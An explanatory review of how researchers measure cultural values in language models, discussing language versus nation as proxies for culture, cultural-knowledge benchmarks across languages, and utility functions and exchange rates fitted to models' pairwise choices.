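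Botswana's result is unsurprising because nearly everyone there shares a language. In Nigeria, the Hausa and Yoruba fell into one cluster, while the Igbo fell into another with the Bemba of Zambia. If an evaluator questions a model in Hausa and compares its answers with the Nigerian average, that average includes the Igbo, whose answers were closer to those of the Bemba than to those of the Hausa.

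South Africa gives the most direct evidence about language, because van Pinxteren separated English speakers from Afrikaans speakers within two of the country's official racial categories. White English speakers and white Afrikaans speakers were in the same cluster, along with the Xhosa, Tswana and others. English and Afrikaans speakers in the category that the survey calls "Colored" also shared a cluster, but a different one. Whether people spoke English or Afrikaans at home was thus a poor guide to their cluster, and their racial category was a better one.

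The survey, the questions and most of the countries also changed between the two studies, so replacing regions with ethnolinguistic groups doesn't fully explain the drop from 91% to 67%. In the five countries that both studies covered, the figures were 87% for regions and 63% for ethnolinguistic groups. The choice of questions may even have favored nations, because Van Pinxteren kept the 32 questions whose national averages correlated with published country scores for culture, and countries differ on these questions. Politics may have had the opposite effect, because the Afrobarometer deals mainly with democracy and government. The Kikuyu stood apart from Kenya's other groups, but they may have been happier with the government because the president at the time was Kikuyu.

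### Most variation is within countries, yet regions cluster by nation

Evaluations that use language as a proxy for culture usually also treat nations as cultures. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) tested that second assumption in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* by combining 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. For four of his dimensions, between 16% and 21% of the variation was between countries and the rest was within them. They conclude that country is often a poor proxy for culture and that occupation, wealth or political freedom may better identify people with similar values. They also note that Hofstede himself found country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in individual answers to his survey.

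The figure of about 80% is rough. Each data point in the analysis is the average of a sample, such as a class of students or a company's managers. Averaging removes the disagreement inside each sample, which makes variation within countries look smaller than it is among individuals. But the samples also differ in occupation, decade and questionnaire, which makes variation within countries look larger. Taras and colleagues also counted the Arab countries as a single unit, so any difference between Egypt and Morocco, for example, was counted as variation within a country.

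The case for occupation is also weaker than it first appears. On Hofstede's dimension of masculinity (roughly, how much people value competition and success), country accounted for 18.5% of the variation and occupation for 12.8%. Taras and colleagues still prefer occupation because it has only seven categories and country has 32. Some allowance for the number of categories is fair, but it doesn't make occupation the better predictor of a sample's answers.

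Their finding can be true at the same time as Minkov and Hofstede's, because one is about variation among people or small samples and the other is about averages of whole regions. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals and leaves the differences between nations intact. Let B be the variance between nations, R the variance between regions of the same nation, and I the variance among people in a region. If a survey interviews n people in each region, the share of variation in the regional averages that lies between nations is:

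Share between nations = B / (B + R + I/n)

If B = 20, R = 4 and I = 76, nations account for 20/100, or 20%, of the variation among single individuals (n = 1). With 100 people per region, I/n falls to 0.76 and the nations' share rises to 20/24.76, or 81%, even though nobody's opinions have changed. A computer could easily sort these regions by nation, but it would often fail to sort the people. If the difference between two equally large nations accounts for 20% of the variation, and opinions in each follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring nation scores above a random person from the other about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

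Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, call this effect the "miracle of aggregation" and defend it. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so individual differences are the wrong thing to study, and that averaging removes random noise. The argument about noise is persuasive when someone ticked the wrong box or was in a bad mood, but less so for a religious minority, whose disagreement with the majority isn't random and still disappears from a town's average. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, treat the study of societies and the study of individual minds as two traditions with different goals.

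Clustering by nation is also compatible with regional cultures inside a nation. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* analyzed answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and found a dimension of individualism that is similar to the one that separates countries and is also related to wealth.

Evidence that values cluster by nation weakens the case for using a prompt language to represent a national culture. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013) reports that regions in Minkov and Hofstede's test formed distinct national clusters even in Latin America and the "Anglo" countries, where neighbors in the analysis often share a language. Akaliyski and colleagues add that linguistic groups explain almost no further variation in values once nationality is known. If they are right, a single Spanish or English answer can't represent several nations. Even the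 correct nation is a weak guide to the values of the person who typed the question, if Taras and colleagues are right.

Which of the two findings matters more depends on the evaluator's claim. An evaluator who reports that a model's answers resemble average opinion in India can defend using the nation as the unit of comparison, but one who reports that the answers suit Indian users needs to know how widely those users differ.

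### Country and individual alignment in Europe

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University measured how much a person's country affects how well a model matches that person. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, always in English, and took each model's most common answer across 20 responses. They analyzed the 45 items that every model answered.

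Unlike the studies that compare a model with a national distribution, this one gives every respondent an alignment score:

Alignment of person p = average over questions of (1 − |p's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options)

The researchers then tried to predict these scores from country alone, from 15 characteristics such as education, income and religion, and from both together. They tested every prediction on respondents they had not used to fit it. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in alignment for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. The 15 characteristics alone explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and characteristics combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

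Swedes had the highest average alignment and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.09. The widest gap for any single characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and two other groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also matched the models better. Since countries differ in education, income and religion, the researchers reweighted each national sample to resemble the whole survey on all three. This barely reduced the differences between countries. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

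These percentages describe alignment and can't be compared with Hofstede's 4.2%, which describes values. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a Swede who answers 8 and a Bulgarian who answers 2 have the same alignment with it, although they disagree strongly with each other. Each person's score is also an average over dozens of questions, which removes noise as averaging over people does.

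Some of the variation could also come from models that stay near the middle of the scale and so match people who avoid extreme answers. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and found that it doesn't explain their main results but may affect some of them. They report that Mistral Large stays near the middle, as does a Claude model identified as Opus 4.7 in the main text and Opus 4.6 in the appendix. If it is Opus 4.6, the highest figure for country, 27.8%, deserves particular caution.

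The result also depends on the choice of questions. Of the survey's questions, 21 describe an imaginary person, for instance by a trait or a value, and ask how similar the respondent is. For the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and Mistral's medium-sized model, country explained much less of the variation on these more abstract questions than on the full set, and less than the personal characteristics did. The full set also includes topics such as climate change, the European Union and the rights of gay couples, where national politics and media probably influence the answers.

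The models in this study answered only in English, so the differences between countries did not come from changing the prompt language. The study could be extended to language groups, since the European Social Survey also asks people which language they speak most at home. Adding that answer to the predictions would show whether Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians match a model differently after accounting for education, income and religion.

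## Questions whose language and cultural content vary separately

A user can ask in Spanish how people in China drink tea. The question's language is Spanish and its subject is Chinese culture, and an evaluator can change either one without changing the other. Experiments with country cues vary where the user comes from, whereas this design varies which culture the question is about. Most studies of this kind use factual questions, whose answers an evaluator can mark right or wrong, unlike answers to a value question such as whether divorce is justifiable.

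### Linguistic medium and cultural context

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, distinguish a question's linguistic medium, the language it is written in, from its cultural context, the culture it concerns. They used everyday questions from the existing benchmark BLEnD, such as which sports team is most popular in a country. The same question template has different correct answers for different places.

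The study covers seven languages. The English questions concern the United States, China, Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Iran and West Java, the part of Indonesia where people speak Sundanese. The questions in each of the other six languages concern either the United States or the language's own country or region from that list. Each of the 19 combinations of language and place has 500 questions, for a total of 9,500. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3, gave short answers.

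Accuracy was usually higher when the language of the question matched the culture it asked about. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on questions about China was 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and accuracy on questions about Indonesia was 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. Accuracy on questions about the United States was highest in English. Persian was an exception, since accuracy on questions about Iran was 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English.

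General skill in a language can't explain this pattern. On a translated test of general knowledge, three of the same models scored 12 points lower on average in Indonesian than in English. Weak Indonesian should lower accuracy on every subject, so an advantage only on questions about Indonesia suggests a link between the language and that content. The small loss in Persian may reflect a similar advantage outweighed by the models' weaker Persian. Ying and colleagues note that one model, Bloomz, had little or no Persian training text. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) was designed to separate a model's proficiency in a language from its access to knowledge through that language, which raw accuracy combines.

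Asking about a country in its own language did not remove the models' advantage on questions about the United States. In Spanish, seven of the eight models answered questions about the United States more accurately than questions about Spain, with average accuracy of 72.9% for the United States and 68.1% for Spain. The study includes only one country or region for each language, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

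Translation could also explain the benefit of matching. Every matched question was in its original language, while every mismatched question and its accepted answers were translations. If the English answer list left out a common name for an Indonesian snack, a model that knew the snack could still be marked wrong. Four researchers checked 100 of the American questions that GPT-4o had translated into other languages and gave 97.8% of them full marks, but they didn't check the English versions of the local questions. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark in 14 languages, found a similar pattern. Accuracy on English translations was 36.40%, 8.08% lower than on the original prompts, and the benchmark's researchers suspect that translation lost cultural nuances. An evaluator could test this explanation by translating the Indonesian questions into English and back. If the retranslated questions kept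 their advantage over the English ones, damage from translation would be a less likely cause.

Ying and colleagues also recorded which neurons, the units of a model's network, were most active when two small models answered questions in Chinese. They then excluded those that were also most active for the same question in English. Where matching improved accuracy, the remaining share was generally larger for questions about China than for questions about the United States. This fits the idea that a model can access some knowledge more easily in Chinese than in English, but it is a correlation, and Spanish didn't follow the pattern.

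### Neutral questions and the culture of the answers

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, by Shourya Jain and Paras Chopra, takes the opposite approach, using questions meant to be culturally neutral so that any cultural content must come from the answers. The 20 questions, based on real chatbot conversations, ask for things like a sleep schedule, interview practice or a way to divide retirement savings. One isn't neutral, because it gives the price of a house as "75lacks", a misspelling of *lakh*, the South Asian word for 100,000.

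Five models answered each question ten times in each of six languages. Another model, Cohere's Command A, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, accuracy and practical usefulness. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English to check whether the judge was biased against Hindi. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so the answers first written in Hindi were weaker.

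They then translated all the answers into English and asked a judge model which of six cultures each one reflected. The judge assigned most answers to the culture associated with the original prompt language. Without the translation, it could have labeled every answer in Hindi as Indian without considering the advice.

But translation leaves other clues in place, such as names, currencies and foods. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Surface Cues* that a text's source language became much harder to identify after translation, and harder still after they masked names. Jain and Chopra did not mask anything. A budget in rupees is more useful to most Indians than one in dollars, but both could give the same advice about saving.

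The judge is the weakest part of the study. It had to assign every answer to one of six cultures, one for each language, even if the answer was culturally neutral. Its instructions suggested looking for individualism or collectivism, respect for hierarchy, and references to family or religion. A judge that follows them may label advice Indian because it recommends consulting one's parents, in which case the label reflects the judge's stereotypes as much as the answer. The judge also saw the question, and the paper mentions translating only the answers. If the question was still in Hindi, the judge could infer the culture from the language. A better test would use human readers from several countries, show them only translated text without names, and let them reply that they can't tell.

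Jain and Chopra also tested factual knowledge by asking Qwen3-14B more than 750 questions about 29 regions in the same six languages. Accuracy differed significantly between languages (p ≈ 0.00000001). For comparison, they added strings of random characters to the questions, which lowered accuracy by about the same amount whichever string they used (p = 0.80). Changing the language therefore affected accuracy more than changing the random string did.

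The random strings don't rule out poor translation or weaker competence as explanations, since they don't change the question's language. The significance test also compares languages overall, so if Hindi lowered accuracy equally on questions about India, Brazil and China, the result could be significant without any link between Hindi and India. Ying and colleagues' design gives better evidence of such a link because it compares a language's effect on two kinds of content.

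### Whether language represents country

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a model can infer a country from the prompt language. They wrote 400 questions about how someone would feel in a situation, such as their parents arranging a marriage for them without asking. At least five native speakers in each of six countries chose between joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, and the most common choice counted as correct. The countries were the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. The models answered in English or the local language, with or without "You live in [country]" in the prompt.

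Belay and colleagues report that accuracy in the local languages dropped significantly when the prompt left out the country, and conclude that language alone does not reliably convey cultural context. Their published results show a much smaller drop. The table gives these results as averages over the five countries outside the United States and the ten models tested in all four conditions.

| | English | Local language |
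|---|---|---|
| No country named | 48.7% | 40.1% |
| Country named | 48.0% | 41.1% |

Leaving out the country lowered accuracy in the local languages by just one point on average. The largest drop was in German, from 45.3% to 42.3%, and there was almost none in Amharic, the Ethiopian language in the study. The paper's text reports a 21% gain from naming India in Hindi prompts to GPT-4, but its tables show accuracy of 40% with the country and 41% without.

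Switching from English to the local language lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points, moving the answers away from those of local people whether or not the prompt named the country. This still supports the conclusion that language is a poor substitute for country, but for a different reason. Weaker competence in the local language is a likely cause, because accuracy fell by about 16 points in Amharic and by 1 to 4 in Spanish.

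"Correct" also has a looser meaning here than in a test of facts. English prompts that name no country are identical for every country, so the same GPT-4 answers scored 63% against the Mexican labels and 37% against the Indian ones. Germans chose "neutral" for 87% of the situations, so a program that always answered "neutral", with no knowledge of Germans, would have beaten every model in the study on Germany.

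### Knowledge that the local language doesn't bring out

A model can have a good deal of information about a country and still answer poorly in its language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) presents 49,280 multiple-choice questions about wars, leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries. Each question exists in seven languages. Averaged over those languages, the Mixtral model located 70% of India's monuments correctly and 58% of Germany's. When the questions were in Hindi, it located only 20% of monuments across all nine countries, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. Testing Mixtral on India only in Hindi would badly underestimate how well it can answer questions about the country.

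The reverse mistake is to assume that a model fluent in a language also knows its culture. *MSQA* (2026) calls this the "Illusion of Cultural Alignment". It tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups, and models with strong multilingual performance often had large gaps in their cultural knowledge.

Tanwar and colleagues found that a country's own language was often not the best one for questions about it, which seems to contradict the advantage Ying and colleagues observed when language and country matched. The difference may come from the questions. Tanwar's team took its monuments and leaders from English Wikipedia, while BLEnD asks about everyday habits that people probably describe mostly in their own language. Models in both studies also tended to do best in the questions' original language, which was always English for the monuments and Indonesian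 for BLEnD's questions about Indonesia. Translation could therefore account for part of both results.

#### The explicit–implicit localization gap

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most Japanese pumpkins. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. An explicit prompt names the country, while an implicit one suggests it through the language of the prompt.

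They gave seven models questions with two options, one American and one local, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They defined the gap as follows:

Gap = accuracy in English with "I live in [country]" − accuracy in the local language with no country

The gap was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. For example, the gap was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B.

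This formula compares two conditions that differ in both the prompt's language and whether it names the country, so the gap combines the effect of naming the country with any loss from translation or weaker competence in the language. However, Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding one culturally specific word, such as a local dish or currency, greatly reduced the gap. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it when the language was the only cue.

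The benchmark's answer key also uses language as a proxy for cultural context. When a French prompt asks which city the user probably lives in, the key accepts the French city, although the user could live in Dakar or Montreal. The researchers themselves call language a "noisy proxy." When the prompt didn't state a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining is sensible here, but it makes the model look worse at localization.

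Naming the country made longer texts, such as stories and recipes, more alike, and an AI judge found them more stereotypical. Veselovsky and colleagues tried activation steering instead. They measured how a model's internal state changed when "I live in Turkey" appeared in a prompt, then added that change to the model's state while it answered other prompts. In the one model they tested this way, steering achieved part of the benefit of naming the country and produced more varied texts than explicit prompts did. A change measured with English prompts also worked in other languages, so the model's representation of a country is at least partly separate from the language of the prompt.

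### Knowing a culture's values and endorsing them

Only part of this method applies to values. Asking a model factual questions about India in both Hindi and English, alongside a value survey, can help show whether weak Hindi is affecting its answers.

When prompting in Indonesian raises a model's accuracy on questions about Indonesia, the model has given more correct answers. Questions about the morality of divorce have no answer key. If prompting in Hindi moves a model's answers on divorce closer to the Indian average, the model may have become better at predicting what Indians think, or it may have changed what it recommends. Its similarity score would rise in either case.

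A model can predict a culture's answers without adopting its values. In *CULEMO*'s arranged marriage example, parents choose a spouse without asking. Most American annotators chose anger, while the most common choice in India was neutral. A model that answers "neutral" when told that it lives in India has correctly predicted the most common Indian answer. It hasn't approved of the marriage, and it could, without contradicting itself, advise an Indian user to refuse. According to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), earlier work by Kharchenko and colleagues found that models recognize that countries differ in values but seldom adjust their answers accordingly.

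Evaluators for *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for training models on different countries' values, see two responses and choose which is more typical of values commonly held in, for example, Japan. They then choose which better fits their own values. The instructions warn them that the two may differ.

Researchers could question models in the same way. In both Hindi and English, they could ask what most people in India think about divorce and, in a separate conversation, what an unhappily married user should do. If only the first answer changes with the language, the language has affected the model's estimate of Indian opinion. If the advice changes but the estimate doesn't, better knowledge of Indian opinion can't explain the change.

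## Utilities fitted to a model's choices

A survey question, such as one about divorce, shows how a model rates a single thing. Economists often study values by offering people many pairs of options and inferring from their choices how much each option is worth to them. The resulting utility function gives every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes people prefer.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An evaluator could fit one utility function to a model's choices in English and another to its choices in Chinese, then interpret the difference as a difference between American and Chinese values. That inference from a language to a people is faulty, and the two sets of utilities also can't be compared directly because they are on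 different scales.

### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid impact. They showed each model two at a time, asked which outcome it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times and always presented the pair in both orders, so a model that picked A regardless of content counted as indifferent. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the most informative ones, mainly pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility.

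Models don't choose with perfect consistency, so the researchers fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two average utilities into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the noise term in the denominator, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

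For exchange rates, the outcomes state quantities, such as a number of lives in a particular country. The researchers fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two curves are equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1 for both countries, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, the same as about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If *b* for Japan were 1.6, the rate would be about five, so a modest change in the fitted utilities can halve an exchange rate.

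The researchers inferred the ten-to-one trade from curves and never required GPT-4o to accept it directly. They asked which of two "observations about the state of the world" implied a better world, which isn't quite the same as asking whom to save.

### What "the model's values" covers

These prompts were in English by default. Mazeika and colleagues also elicited preferences from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They correlated the average utilities between languages, showed the results as heatmaps, and concluded that the models' preferences were robust to language changes. This is some evidence against a large language effect on the overall ranking. But the check compares utilities rather than exchange rates, and nearly any sensible set of utilities will place an asteroid impact below a kayak. Such extremes can produce a high correlation even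 if the relative value of American and Japanese lives changes a great deal between languages.

"The model's values" in the headline results therefore means its preferences between short English descriptions, with no user and no task. These preferences may not affect what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred work done for a high-utility outcome over work done for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work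 76.8% of the time. Utilities might still influence other behavior, such as the advice a model gives, but they evidently don't motivate a model as a person's values might motivate a person.

### No common zero or unit

Choice probabilities depend only on the gap between two average utilities, relative to the noise. Adding 5 to every average utility changes no probability, and neither does doubling every average and every standard deviation. The choices therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, and the evaluator has to set both by convention. Because each fit has its own scale, utilities fitted separately in English and Chinese can't be compared directly.

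In the invented example below, the last two columns subtract the utility of "no change" from every figure in that language.

| Outcome | English | Chinese | English, anchored | Chinese, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital opens | 3 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| A park opens | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| No change | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A factory closes | 0 | 4 | −1 | −6 |

The hospital's score of 16 doesn't mean that the model values it more in Chinese. The rankings can be compared, because changing a scale's zero point or unit doesn't change the order. Here the rankings are identical.

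Setting "no change" to zero allows two more comparisons. In either language, a positive number means that the model prefers the outcome to no change. Ratios can also be compared, because the unit cancels out. The hospital is worth twice as much as the park in English and three times as much in Chinese. But the two scales still have no common unit, so the hospital's 6 in Chinese and 2 in English don't show that the model's preference for it is stronger in Chinese.

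A second anchor would supply a unit. If the evaluator sets the hospital at 1 in both languages, the factory closure becomes −0.5 in English and −1 in Chinese. This assumes that the hospital matters equally in both, which the evaluator can't confirm from the choices. If the hospital mattered less in Chinese, everything else would appear to matter more in Chinese than it does.

Measuring utility gaps in units of noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model prefers the hospital to the park in 98% of English prompts, which implies a gap of about 2.05 times the noise. If it misreads a fifth of the Chinese prompts and answers those at random, it will choose the hospital in only 88% of Chinese prompts, and the gap will shrink to 1.2 times the noise. Its preferences would look weaker in Chinese only because it reads Chinese less well.

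Exchange rates between lives avoid the problem of scale. Each rate is found by setting two utility curves from the same language equal, so changing the zero or unit of that language's utilities doesn't affect it. An evaluator could directly compare a rate of ten to one in English with a rate of four to one in Chinese, if the translations were sound and the difference exceeded the noise.

### The same choices in five contexts

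Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when it chooses during different tasks. They used 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, world events, AI agency and the AI's own survival. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The models could reason before answering. Each of the 1,225 possible pairs appeared ten times in each order in each of the five contexts, for 122,500 choices per model. The researchers fitted utilities separately for each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero.

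The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average across models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes involving human lives were among the least stable. When the researchers ranked only those outcomes, the correlation between each model's two most dissimilar contexts averaged 0.71. In the school essay context, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

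Trhlik and colleagues also report changes in exchange rates, which they define as the ratio of two anchored utilities, not as a number of lives. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this gap is due to chance, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The ratio also becomes unstable when the outcome in the denominator is barely better or worse than no change, which may explain why some pairs shifted more than thirtyfold. The results for human lives measured against a gain of a million dollars are probably more reliable, since the utility of that gain should be well above zero. For these, the largest ratio was typically 1.84 times the smallest.

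All the prompts were in English, so the study can't show how much utilities depend on language. It does show that particular trade-offs can change a lot even with a correlation of 0.96. Trade-offs could change similarly between languages, despite the correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found. The same design would be easy to adapt, since each additional language would need 24,500 votes per model.

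### Choices and prices in other languages

No published study appears to report separate exchange rates between lives for two prompt languages. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) ran the closest large experiment, in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They asked 19 models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, using 460 scenarios machine-translated into 107 languages. They recorded how often a model spared, for example, humans over pets or the young over the old, but didn't fit utilities. The resulting percentages have the same zero and unit in every language.

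Every model's choices varied between languages, but some of the variation resembles guessing. Llama 3.1 70B always saved humans over pets in most languages but saved pets more often in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. It chose the fitter person about half the time in another group, which included Hungarian and Kazakh. Random answers would also move a model's choices toward 50%. Jin and colleagues also compared the models with people in 130 countries, matching languages to countries by number of speakers. They warn that their translations can't distinguish Spain's Spanish from Mexico's.

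Prices can also be compared between languages. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all since superseded, to decide for a user whether to accept money for waiting an extra hour for an appointment. They estimated the sum a model would accept half the time.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
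| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

An evaluator who tested only Claude might conclude that Dutch speakers value their time nearly twice as much as French speakers do, but the results from Llama and DeepSeek would suggest the opposite. Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were adjusting for the cost of living, but the prices don't clearly fit that explanation.

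Claude's price varied from €6.51 to €12.60 with small changes to the English prompt, such as writing in the first person or naming the type of appointment. Its Chinese price is only just outside that range, while its Dutch price is far above it. The prices over €1,000 may reflect a tendency to answer "no" in certain languages rather than a high value on time. The researchers could have tested this by also asking whether the user should decline the offer.

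An older study of patience shows how much such results can depend on the method. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose a larger, later reward over a smaller, sooner one 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% in Russian. GPT-4 showed a similar gap between those two languages, but the overall ranking of the languages differed significantly between the two models, and again when the models reasoned before choosing.

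### What a difference between languages would mean

Suppose an evaluator found that a model traded ten American lives for one Japanese life when prompted in English but only four when prompted in Chinese, and that the gap persisted across several translations and rewordings. This would justify the claim that the model's trade-offs depend on the prompt language. It would matter to a hospital or aid agency that used the model in both languages, because similar cases could get different recommendations.

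It would not show that Chinese people would accept four to one, or that Americans would accept ten to one, because neither group made any of the choices. To compare the model with them, the evaluator would have to give the same pairs to samples of people in China and the United States and fit utilities to their answers. Each set of utilities would have its own zero and unit, so only rankings, anchored ratios and exchange rates could be compared with the model's.
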